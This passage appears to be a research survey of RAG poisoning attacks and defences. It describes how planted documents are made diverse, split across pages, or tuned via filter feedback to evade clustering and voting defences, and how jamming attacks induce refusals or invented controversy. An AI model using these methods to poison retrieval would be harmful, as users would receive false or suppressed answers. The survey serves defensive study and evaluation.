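*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, covers 47 entries on poisoning and related attacks. It rates adaptive testing as "low concern" in 51% of them, and the rest have weaker tests or none.

Adaptive attackers can differ in what they know about a defence and what access they have. Some know only how that type of defence works. Others can see the score the defence gives each draft of a poisoned document, or can query the finished system and revise their documents until the answer changes.

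### Divide and Doubt

The broadest comparison is in *Divide and Doubt*. A team at Duke University tested an undefended system and eight defences on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as readers. They planted five documents per question, and the retriever returned five. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the attacker's answer and left out the correct one.

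The planted documents support the same false answer in different styles and with different details, and one of them casts doubt on the competing evidence. Their average similarity to one another on HotpotQA was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for PoisonedRAG's texts. The team finished the documents before the tests and used no feedback from the defences or the readers.

The table gives average attack success over the three readers, for an attacker without access to the retriever.

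| Defence | Main method | HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA, new attack | Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| TrustRAG (Zhou and colleagues) | Clustering, then the model's knowledge | 2% | 29% | 4% | 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | Clustering, then consistency checks | 2% | 26% | 4% | 19% |
| RAGDefender | Removing a group of similar documents | 92% | 91% | 82% | 83% |
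| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | Odd wording and close matches | 6% | 64% | 58% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | Keyword voting | 68% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Largest consistent set | 93% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Astute RAG | The model's knowledge | 48% | 63% | 32% | 38% |
| InstructRAG | Written reasons | 79% | 81% | 76% | 84% |

On HotpotQA, the new attack raised the average success rate from 2.33% to 29.00% against TrustRAG and to 26.33% against SeCon-RAG. When the attacker had access to the retriever, the rates were 36.33% against TrustRAG and 38.00% against SeCon-RAG.

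A further test with Qwen links this rise to the looser grouping. When the team rebuilt the planted documents without a limit on shared wording, the share that survived the clustering filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%, and average attack success against the two defences fell from 43.6% to 26.5%. Success against the undefended system stayed above 90%, so the limit helped the attack only when there was a filter to evade. However, the team's versions of TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG use the same kind of first filter, so their similar results do not independently confirm each other.

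The largest change on HotpotQA was against RAGuard. This may be because PoisonedRAG's texts copy the question and RAGuard checks for unusually close matches, but the team did not isolate the cause.

The voting results need a different explanation. In a separate run with the same retriever, planted documents filled 98.4% of the places on HotpotQA, so most lists contained no honest document. RobustRAG's certificates require useful honest documents to outnumber planted ones, and ReliabilityRAG's main theorem allows at most one fifth of the list to be planted. ReliabilityRAG's failure on about 92% of questions therefore does not refute the theorem, but it shows how much the defence depends on that limit. PoisonedRAG's older texts did just as well against ReliabilityRAG. RobustRAG failed less often, on about 70% of HotpotQA questions, although these lists were equally far outside its guarantee.

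RAGDefender has a similar problem. If all five documents are planted and it removes two, the reader still gets three false documents.

When every retrieved document is false, even a perfect filter leaves the language model with only its own knowledge. The team did not report how often the defended systems answered correctly.

### Mixing several attacks

An attacker could also vary the planted documents by mixing several existing attacks. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ShieldRAG* by choosing the method for each planted document at random from three attacks, including PoisonedRAG. They used 100 questions from each of three datasets and retrieved five documents per question, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives attack success on HotpotQA.

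| Documents planted | No defence, GPT-4o | TrustRAG, GPT-4o | TrustRAG, Mistral-Nemo-12B | TrustRAG, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 46% | 54% | 12% |
| 2 | 52% | 10% | 5% | 13% |
| 3 | 69% | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| 4 | 67% | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| 5 | 92% | 5% | 8% | 21% |

Mixing documents from different attacks clearly helped the attacker get past TrustRAG's clustering only with Llama. Five mixed documents succeeded on 21% of questions with that model, compared with 7% to 11% for five documents from a single attack. With GPT-4o, the rates were 5% for mixed documents and 5% to 8% for a single attack. Documents from different attacks can still be close in meaning, and unlike the Duke team's documents, these were not chosen to be far apart.

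TrustRAG did worst against a single planted document, and with GPT-4o it barely changed the outcome. On Natural Questions, attacks on GPT-4o with one document succeeded 39% of the time without a defence and 35% with TrustRAG. Zhou and colleagues reported the same figures for clustering alone, so these runs may have left out TrustRAG's second stage, which is meant to handle a lone document.

Wei and colleagues also propose a defence, ShieldRAG. It first removes documents that share too few or too many words with the question, then generates an answer from each remaining document alone. It uses each answer to search again, excluding the documents it has already used. The language model extracts evidence from the new results, adds information from its training and writes the final answer. ShieldRAG takes nearly five times as long as ordinary RAG.

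With GPT-4o and five mixed documents on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 3% of questions and ShieldRAG answered 81% correctly, but GPT-4o answered 82% correctly with no documents. Llama answered 57% correctly with ShieldRAG and 56% without documents. ShieldRAG kept the attack from overriding answers the models could already give, but these results give little evidence that it could use a poisoned collection to answer questions the models couldn't answer alone.

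### A false claim split between two documents

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which no single document states the false answer. In the bridge example, one planted page might date a nearby tunnel and another might link the tunnel's opening to the bridge's. A model that combines the two infers the wrong year. The attacker also tunes the documents' wording by querying the target system, about 42 times per question on average.

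The researchers planted two poisoned documents per question and retrieved ten, so unpoisoned documents were normally a large majority. The table gives the success rates with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the reader.

| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| RAGDefender | 28.9% | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| FilterRAG | 40.6% | 15.3% | 57.0% |
| RAGForensics | 48.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
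| ReliabilityRAG | 56.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% |
| Attention-variance filter | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% |

RAGDefender was the best filter on two of the three datasets, although it had failed on 91% of HotpotQA questions in *Divide and Doubt*. In these tests, most of the documents left after filtering were not poisoned. Splitting the claim and tuning the wording still helped the attacker. By comparison, two PoisonedRAG texts succeeded against RAGDefender on only 1% to 13% of questions.

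The ReliabilityRAG result is more troubling than its failure in the Duke test, because two planted documents in ten is within the share its theorem allows. The theorem also requires the system to detect most contradictions between planted and honest answers, and a page about a tunnel doesn't contradict a page about a bridge. However, Zhang and colleagues describe a version that looks for contradictions between passages, while the original compares answers written from each passage alone. In its experiments, the original also dropped passages that gave no answer, which would probably have removed at least one of the two planted documents.

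Zhang and colleagues also propose answering from each document separately, then taking a majority vote. This reduced attack success across the datasets and readers they tried, but it also markedly reduced accuracy on unpoisoned HotpotQA questions, because the correct answers there often depend on combining documents too.

InceptionRAG's developers found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack, with success on Natural Questions rising from 46% for Llama-2-7B to 88% for Gemini. They attribute this to better reasoning. Dahal and Xiong found no such pattern in a related test, where the false answer was supposed to follow from one planted passage and one honest one. Of 311 cases, the attack succeeded and needed both passages in seven with Llama-3-8B and in none with Llama-3.1-70B. InceptionRAG's tuned wording may explain some of the difference, since its success with Gemini on Natural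 Questions was 42% without that tuning.

### When the attacker can see the filter's score

Wei and colleagues also tested ShieldRAG against an attacker who knew the limits of its word-overlap filter and saw each draft's score. With up to ten rewrites per question, the attacker raised the average number of planted documents that passed the first filter from 1.07 to 2.27 out of five, and attack success from 20% to 27%. The researchers leave for later work a stronger attacker who also sees the system's final answers.

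Li and colleagues report similarly modest losses for CoordGuard's always-filter mode. The attack success rate rose from 18.0% to 21.9% when the attacker chose drafts with lower scores, and to 23% when the attacker also tested drafts on a reader. Documents written with looser coordination reached 29.0%. These rates are well below the 59% for an undefended system in the score-based test, but nobody optimised an attack against the complete defence, and the Duke team did not test CoordGuard.

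### Whether more layers help

A second layer helps if it stops attacks that pass the first. In the Duke test with Qwen, about 90% of the retrieved planted documents survived the clustering filter, yet the attack succeeded on 43.6% of questions, compared with 93.0% without a defence. The later checks, which draw on the model's own knowledge, must have stopped many attacks that the filter missed.

Removing any one of five parts of ShieldRAG raised attack success from 5% to between 10% and 22% in tests with Llama and five mixed documents on Natural Questions. But ShieldRAG's second search uses the same corpus as the first, and it still returned a planted document for 58% of questions.

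Layers can also share a weakness, as with TriShieldRAG, whose later layers gave little protection once the attacker stopped copying the question.

Two detectors with opposite weaknesses might make a better pair. Dahal and Xiong tested one that looks for an unusual gap in the retrieval scores, with its threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. On HotpotQA, it stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks that used one planted document, but none of 96 that used five, because five high scores leave no gap. Clustering is weak against one planted document but stronger against several. The pair would still miss some attacks, since the gap detector stopped only 32 of 64 single-document attacks on Natural Questions and the Duke team's documents can get past clustering.

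Instructing the model to be careful is a much simpler layer of defence, but it can make things worse. When Dahal and Xiong told the reader model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of questions on which it endorsed the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, as judged by a language model.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports three attacks on a layered system, each aimed at a different layer, and none did better than the ordinary attack. This result is less reassuring than it appears, because in the second batch of tests only the layer that guards the writing of the answer was switched on. Two of the three attacks therefore faced a system without the layer each was meant to evade, and one of those two could produce planted text for only 32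 of its 72 targets.

### Why published results disagree

Results for the same defence can vary widely between papers. On HotpotQA, an attack with five PoisonedRAG documents succeeded against TrustRAG on 2% to 3% of questions in *Divide and Doubt* and 7% to 8% in Wei and colleagues' tests. Dahal and Xiong, who adapted parts of TrustRAG to a common test system, measured a rate of 32% by string matching, but about 10% with a judge, counting only the questions it could decide.

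The scoring rule can change which defence looks better. With one planted document on Natural Questions, Dahal and Xiong used string matching to count 46 successful attacks against TrustRAG and 42 against keyword voting. When they used a judge that ignored false answers a reply mentioned only to reject, the counts were 7 and 20. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 replies for which it gave a definite verdict, but was uncertain about another 26.

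*DenialRAG* counts any reply that contains the attacker's answer as a successful attack, while the Duke team excluded replies that also contained the correct answer. Their success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

A filter can seem effective because the people testing it produced documents that were easier to catch, even if they used the same attack. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* reports that a perplexity limit missed all of PoisonedRAG's own Natural Questions passages, but only 6.2% of the passages that the researchers generated from the attack's template for a medical corpus.

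Attack success also depends on the retriever. The Duke team replaced Contriever with another dense retriever, DPR, and left the planted documents and the defences unchanged. Planted documents then filled 43% of the places instead of 86%, and average attack success across eight configurations fell from 58.9% to 40.8%.

Most of these tests use only 100 questions per dataset, so an observed success rate of 29% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 21% to 39%. Averaging over three readers reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because all three answer the same questions. The rise from 2% to 29% against TrustRAG is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of one or two points between defences is very weak evidence that one is better.

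### Tests on newer models

The reader models in *Divide and Doubt* have seven or eight billion parameters, and the strongest reader in the ShieldRAG tests is GPT-4o, from 2024. Zhang and colleagues included the newer Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning and Qwen-3.5-Plus, but tested the five existing filters on Gemini-2.0-Flash. None of these studies uses one of the strongest models of late 2026 as the reader when testing a defence against an adaptive attacker.

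The closest evidence comes from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on which Li and colleagues repeated their standard, non-adaptive attack. The model gave the attacker's answer to 52.8% of exposed questions without a defence, 47.7% with voting and 14.5% with CoordGuard's always-filter mode. Each rate was within about five percentage points of the rate for the older Qwen2.5-7B. A much stronger reader might do better because it knows more of the answers, or it might do worse if it is also better at joining the two halves of a split claim.

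## What is lost when the outlier was right

In Case C of the bridge example, nobody is attacking the system, and the only page with the right year, 1937, is an honest correction. Voting, ReliabilityRAG and filters that look for unusual influence could all reject that page.

An accurate document can be an outlier for ordinary reasons. On the day a journal retracts a study, nearly every page about the study still presents its result as sound. A product recall, a new measurement or an archive that nobody else has consulted can also be the only correct source among the retrieved documents. Removing close groups causes a similar loss. Li and colleagues found that CoordGuard lost accuracy on clean questions mostly where a single source held the answer.

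### Why documents disagree

Whether a system should drop a page that disagrees with the others depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four reasons and matches each with the response a person would probably give. The bridge examples here are invented.

| Reason | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several valid answers | Trains first crossed in 1932 and cars in 1937 | Give both and explain what each refers to |
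| The facts changed | An old page gives last year's toll | Give the newest figure |
| Experts or the public disagree | Historians dispute whether the bridge was worth its cost | Summarise the positions neutrally |
| A source is wrong or deceptive | A page gives a year in which nothing opened | Leave the false answer out |

The first and third rows are easy to confuse. Cattan and colleagues separate them by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once. Search extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 as the year Toyota began, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different company divisions and the first cars. A filter that kept only the most common year would have removed correct information.

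Cattan and colleagues had trained annotators label 458 questions, each with about nine Google results. The results gave incompatible answers to 182 of the questions. The annotators attributed 115 of these conflicts to differing opinions or research, 62 to outdated information and five to misinformation. The researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreement, so these rates are not typical of all questions, and a system under attack would retrieve more false pages. But in ordinary search results, a defence that treated every contradiction as a sign of poisoning would usually be wrong.

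Models have difficulty telling the causes apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five tested, named the right category for 65% of the questions. Giving models the correct category raised the share of suitable responses by 24 percentage points on average. Having them work out the category first raised it by nine. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### ConflictRAG

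Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build this sorting into their system, *ConflictRAG*. They give the example of a question about vitamin D for which the retriever returns two guidelines, one from 2010 recommending 400 international units and one from 2020 recommending 600 to 800. An ordinary system may blend the two without indicating that they differ. If four pages repeated the 2010 figure, a vote would choose the outdated advice.

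The system looks for conflicts in three steps.

1. It pairs up the retrieved documents, which makes ten pairs for a list of five, and computes an embedding of each document together with the question.
2. Small neural networks compare the two embeddings in each pair. One decides whether the documents conflict, and the other labels the pair as a factual conflict, a temporal conflict, a conflict of opinion or no conflict.
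3. If the first network's confidence is below 0.7, a language model judges the pair instead.

For a temporal conflict, such as the vitamin D example, the system prefers the newest source and notes the change. For a conflict of opinion, it presents each view with its source. For a factual conflict, a language model scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. A criterion counts for more if it separates the documents clearly, and the system ranks each document by

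closeness = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

where D⁺ is its distance from an ideal set of scores and D⁻ is its distance from the worst set. This ranking chose the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when the language model chose directly.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. The second row is a form of outlier suppression, in which an inference model finds contradictions and the reader receives only a consistent subset.

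| Method | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2 | 53.4 | 46.8 |
| Consistent subset only | 57.8 | 61.5 | 55.1 |
| One prompt to find and resolve conflicts | 63.1 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

Suppression helped, but resolving conflicts by type helped more. When Wang and colleagues made the system treat every conflict as factual, its score on NQ-Conflict fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. Part of ConflictRAG's lead comes from the grading, since the model that judged the answers scored them 2.2 to 2.5 points lower when the notes about conflicts were removed. The second network also often mislabeled conflicts, choosing the right label for 74% of pairs on NQ-Conflict and 66% on AmbigQA.

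None of these tests includes an attacker who knows the rules. Authority and recency count most, and a planted page can cite an official body and be dated yesterday. The rules that would keep the correction in Case C could therefore also promote the planted page in Case A. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency score may favour a mistaken majority, although removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points. ConflictRAG also uses the documents' answer when it contradicts the model's own knowledge, which would be a mistake in Case B.

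### A debate between documents

Several kinds of disagreement can occur in one list of documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset for testing this. Each of its 500 questions has one to three valid answers, usually because several people or things share a name, and one to three documents support each answer. For each question, the researchers also added up to two documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or poor-quality documents. On average, a list has 5.5 documents, 3.8 of which support a valid answer.

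In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the professor of the same name in 1956, while an altered document gives 1998. A system gets credit only if it gives every valid answer and no false ones. It has to keep 1956 even if only one document supports it, and drop 1998, which may have just as much support.

Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document its own advocate.

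1. A separate copy of the language model, called an agent, reads each document and answers the question from it alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers, decides which ones can stand together and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads that explanation and its own document again, then defends or changes its answer.
4. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

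The table shows the percentage of RAMDocs questions that each method answered completely and without error.

| Reader | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

The gains over a single prompt were only two to six points, and even the best system failed on nearly two-thirds of the questions. MADAM-RAG gained more on tests that contained only one of the problems. With Qwen, it beat the single prompt by 11.5 points on AmbigDocs, where the questions are ambiguous but no document is false, and by 19.2 points on FaithEval, where some documents contradict the one right answer.

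MADAM-RAG's separate agents protect minority answers. When Wang and colleagues kept one document for one valid answer and raised the support for another from one document to three, the single prompt's accuracy fell by up to 8%, while MADAM-RAG's changed little. False documents did more harm. When two valid answers had one document each and the number of false documents rose from one to three, the single prompt and Astute RAG both lost 46% in accuracy. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but stayed higher than theirs.

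In the Michael Jordan example, the aggregator can keep two answers because they concern two people, but in Case C it cannot keep both years because they refer to the same opening. The page giving 1937 gets an advocate, but so would a planted page, and the debate brings in no evidence from outside the list.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Wang and colleagues argue that repeating misinformation can do more harm than missing a correct answer. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this should affect a filter.

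Suppose every lone contradictory document is either planted or a true correction, and the reader believes the document if the system keeps it. Admitting a planted one costs 10 points of harm, and dropping a true one costs 4. The average harm per document is

L = r · (1 − d) · 10 + (1 − r) · f · 4

where r is the share of these documents that are planted, d is the share of planted ones the filter removes, and f is the share of true ones it removes. The filter gives each document a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The last four columns of the table show the total harm from 100 such documents at different values of r.

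| Documents removed | d | f | r = 1% | r = 10% | r = 30% | r = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | **10** | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Score above 0.9 | 40% | 2% | 14 | **67** | 186 | 363 |
| Score above 0.7 | 70% | 15% | 62 | 84 | **132** | 204 |
| Score above 0.5 | 90% | 40% | 159 | 154 | 142 | **124** |
| All | 100% | 100% | 396 | 360 | 280 | 160 |

The best rule in each column is in bold. When attacks are rare, even a good filter does more harm than no filter, although a planted document is counted as two and a half times as harmful as a lost correction. As attacks become more common, the best threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5. Removing every outlier is never the best rule in this table, and would be best only if more than about 71% of outliers were planted.

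The best threshold depends on the penalties for errors as well as on the rate. If the lone document might be a drug recall, and the penalty for losing it is 20 points instead of 4, the best threshold at r = 30% rises from 0.7 back to 0.9.

If the system can estimate the probability p that a document is planted, it should remove the document when 10p is greater than 4(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 29%. This cut-off doesn't change with the attack rate, but the suspicion score needed to reach it does. Nobody knows the attack rate precisely, and it varies by topic. An attacker has more reason to target reviews of a diet pill than the opening date of a bridge, so a single suspicion-score threshold will be too strict for some questions and too lenient for others.

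### Showing both answers, searching again or abstaining

A system can also show the user that its sources disagree by giving both answers with their sources. Suppose, in the same invented example, that this loses 3 points if the lone document is planted, because it creates some false doubt, and 1 point if the document is true, because the user has to do some checking. Showing both answers is then the best choice when p is between 12.5% and 50%. The system should accept the document when p is lower and drop it when p is higher.

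For the bridge, the model might answer that three travel sites give 1932 and the harbour authority's correction gives 1937. Reporting both dates lets users judge the sources, but only if they can tell a good one from a bad one. It also gives a planted claim more attention than it deserves. In Cattan and colleagues' scheme, a response that presents a false date alongside the true one is unsuitable.

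A second search can settle some disputes before the user sees them, but searching the same corpus again can return more planted pages, as it often did in the ShieldRAG tests. A search for the disputed claim, such as the authority's notice of the opening ceremony, is more likely to find new evidence, particularly in a separate collection.

If the evidence remains inadequate, the system can abstain, which is safer than guessing about a medicine dose. But Mishra and colleagues argue that refusing whenever sources disagree is no better than answering with false confidence, because a carefully limited answer is often possible.

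### EvidentialRAG

EvidentialRAG, which Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, describe, uses an uncertainty score to choose between answering, explaining the disagreement and abstaining. A small language model reads each document and gives an amount of evidence, eⱼ, to each of the M candidate answers. The system converts these amounts into

belief in answer j = eⱼ / S  and  uncertainty = M / S

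where S is the total evidence plus M. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. Suppose there are two candidate years and a page provides 8 units of evidence for 1932. S is then 10, the belief in 1932 is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. An irrelevant page provides no evidence, so its uncertainty is 1.

To combine two documents, the system calculates their conflict, K, by multiplying each belief in the first by each belief in a different answer in the second and adding the results. The combined uncertainty is

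U = u₁u₂ + λK

where u₁ and u₂ are the two uncertainties and λ, set to 0.6, controls how much of the conflict becomes uncertainty. The system divides the rest between the answers in proportion to their remaining support. If one page gives 1932 and another gives 1937, each with a belief of 0.8, then K is 0.64 and U is 0.04 + 0.384, or 0.42. If both pages give 1932, U is only 0.04.

The system adds the other documents one at a time. It answers directly if the final U is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if U is from 0.35 up to 0.65, and abstains if U is 0.65 or more.

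Hossain and colleagues tested this on questions from the CRAG benchmark whose retrieved evidence was ambiguous or contradictory. EvidentialRAG made unsupported claims in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for the best alternative and 68.4% for ordinary RAG. It acknowledged and explained the conflict in 51.2% of cases, compared with 35.2% and 12.1%. This second measure covers whether a system reports the disagreement honestly, not whether it can identify the correct side.

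The system abstained on 39.2% of these questions, but on only 5.2% of a set of multi-step questions without deliberate conflicts. The default thresholds may be too cautious. Raising them to 0.5 and 0.8 cut abstentions to 28.4% and unsupported claims to 32.1%, but the system also explained slightly fewer conflicts.

The formula's result depends on the order in which the system reads documents, a weakness that matters for lone documents. The table applies the formula to the bridge cases, with a belief of 0.8 for every relevant page.

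| Case | Order | Final U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | Page giving 1937 comes last | 0.48 | Explains the disagreement |
| A or C | Page giving 1937 comes first | 0.08 | Answers 1932 |
| B | Planted pages come last | 0.12 | Answers 1937 |
| B | Planted pages come first | 0.34 | Answers 1932 |

In Case C, a correction at the top of the list would therefore have almost no effect, but at the bottom it would make the system report a dispute. In Case B, the system gives the attacker's answer with little uncertainty if the planted pages come last. EvidentialRAG also treats all sources as equally reliable, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that its evaluator may behave differently when someone has manipulated the retrieved documents.

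### An attacker who only wants doubt

Abstaining protects users from false answers, but some attackers would be satisfied with no answer. A restaurant owner, for example, might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call attacks that block answers jamming. They point out that a refusal is harder to recognize as an attack than a false answer is, because models often decline to answer and a refusal contains no claim to check.

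The attacker planted one document per question, and the system retrieved five documents for each. The system then stopped answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the model, retriever, dataset and type of refusal. The attacker needed to query the system repeatedly but did not need to know which models it used.

The attack had limits. Documents tuned against one small model blocked answers to at most 13% of questions when used against larger commercial and open models. The planted text was also odd enough for a perplexity check to catch most of it. Retrieving ten documents instead of three reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 26% with one model, but only from 60% to 51% with another.

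Later attacks avoid some of these limits. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the original method worked on 21.5% of Natural Questions targets with GPT-5.2, and that a filter for hidden instructions reduced that to 5.0%. The paper's own attack, which exploits safety rules that many models share, remained effective after filtering.

Attackers can also exploit a system that shows both sides. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes planted documents that lead the model to discuss the question fluently without committing to an answer, often because of a controversy the attacker invented. The attack produced such replies more than 79% of the time and open refusals less than 15% of the time. A user would probably conclude that the facts were uncertain.

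The argument that doubt usually does less harm than a false belief is reasonable for a medicine dose, where a warned patient can ask a pharmacist. It doesn't help when the attacker's only aim is to hide a complaint.

A better reply is to make it harder for a poisoned page to create doubt. Reading documents separately should help, because a page that only says the answer is unknown produces "I don't know", which RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both ignore. A page that invents a controversy could still add a contradictory answer, but the system can require independent support for that answer before it reports a dispute. That requirement would also hide the lone correction in Case C, unless a second search found the authority's notice.

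The operator can also treat a new refusal as a warning. If the system abstains on a question it answered last week, the operator can check which documents have since entered the list and ask again without them. An honest retraction would trigger the same check, so a person would still have to read the new document before removing it.
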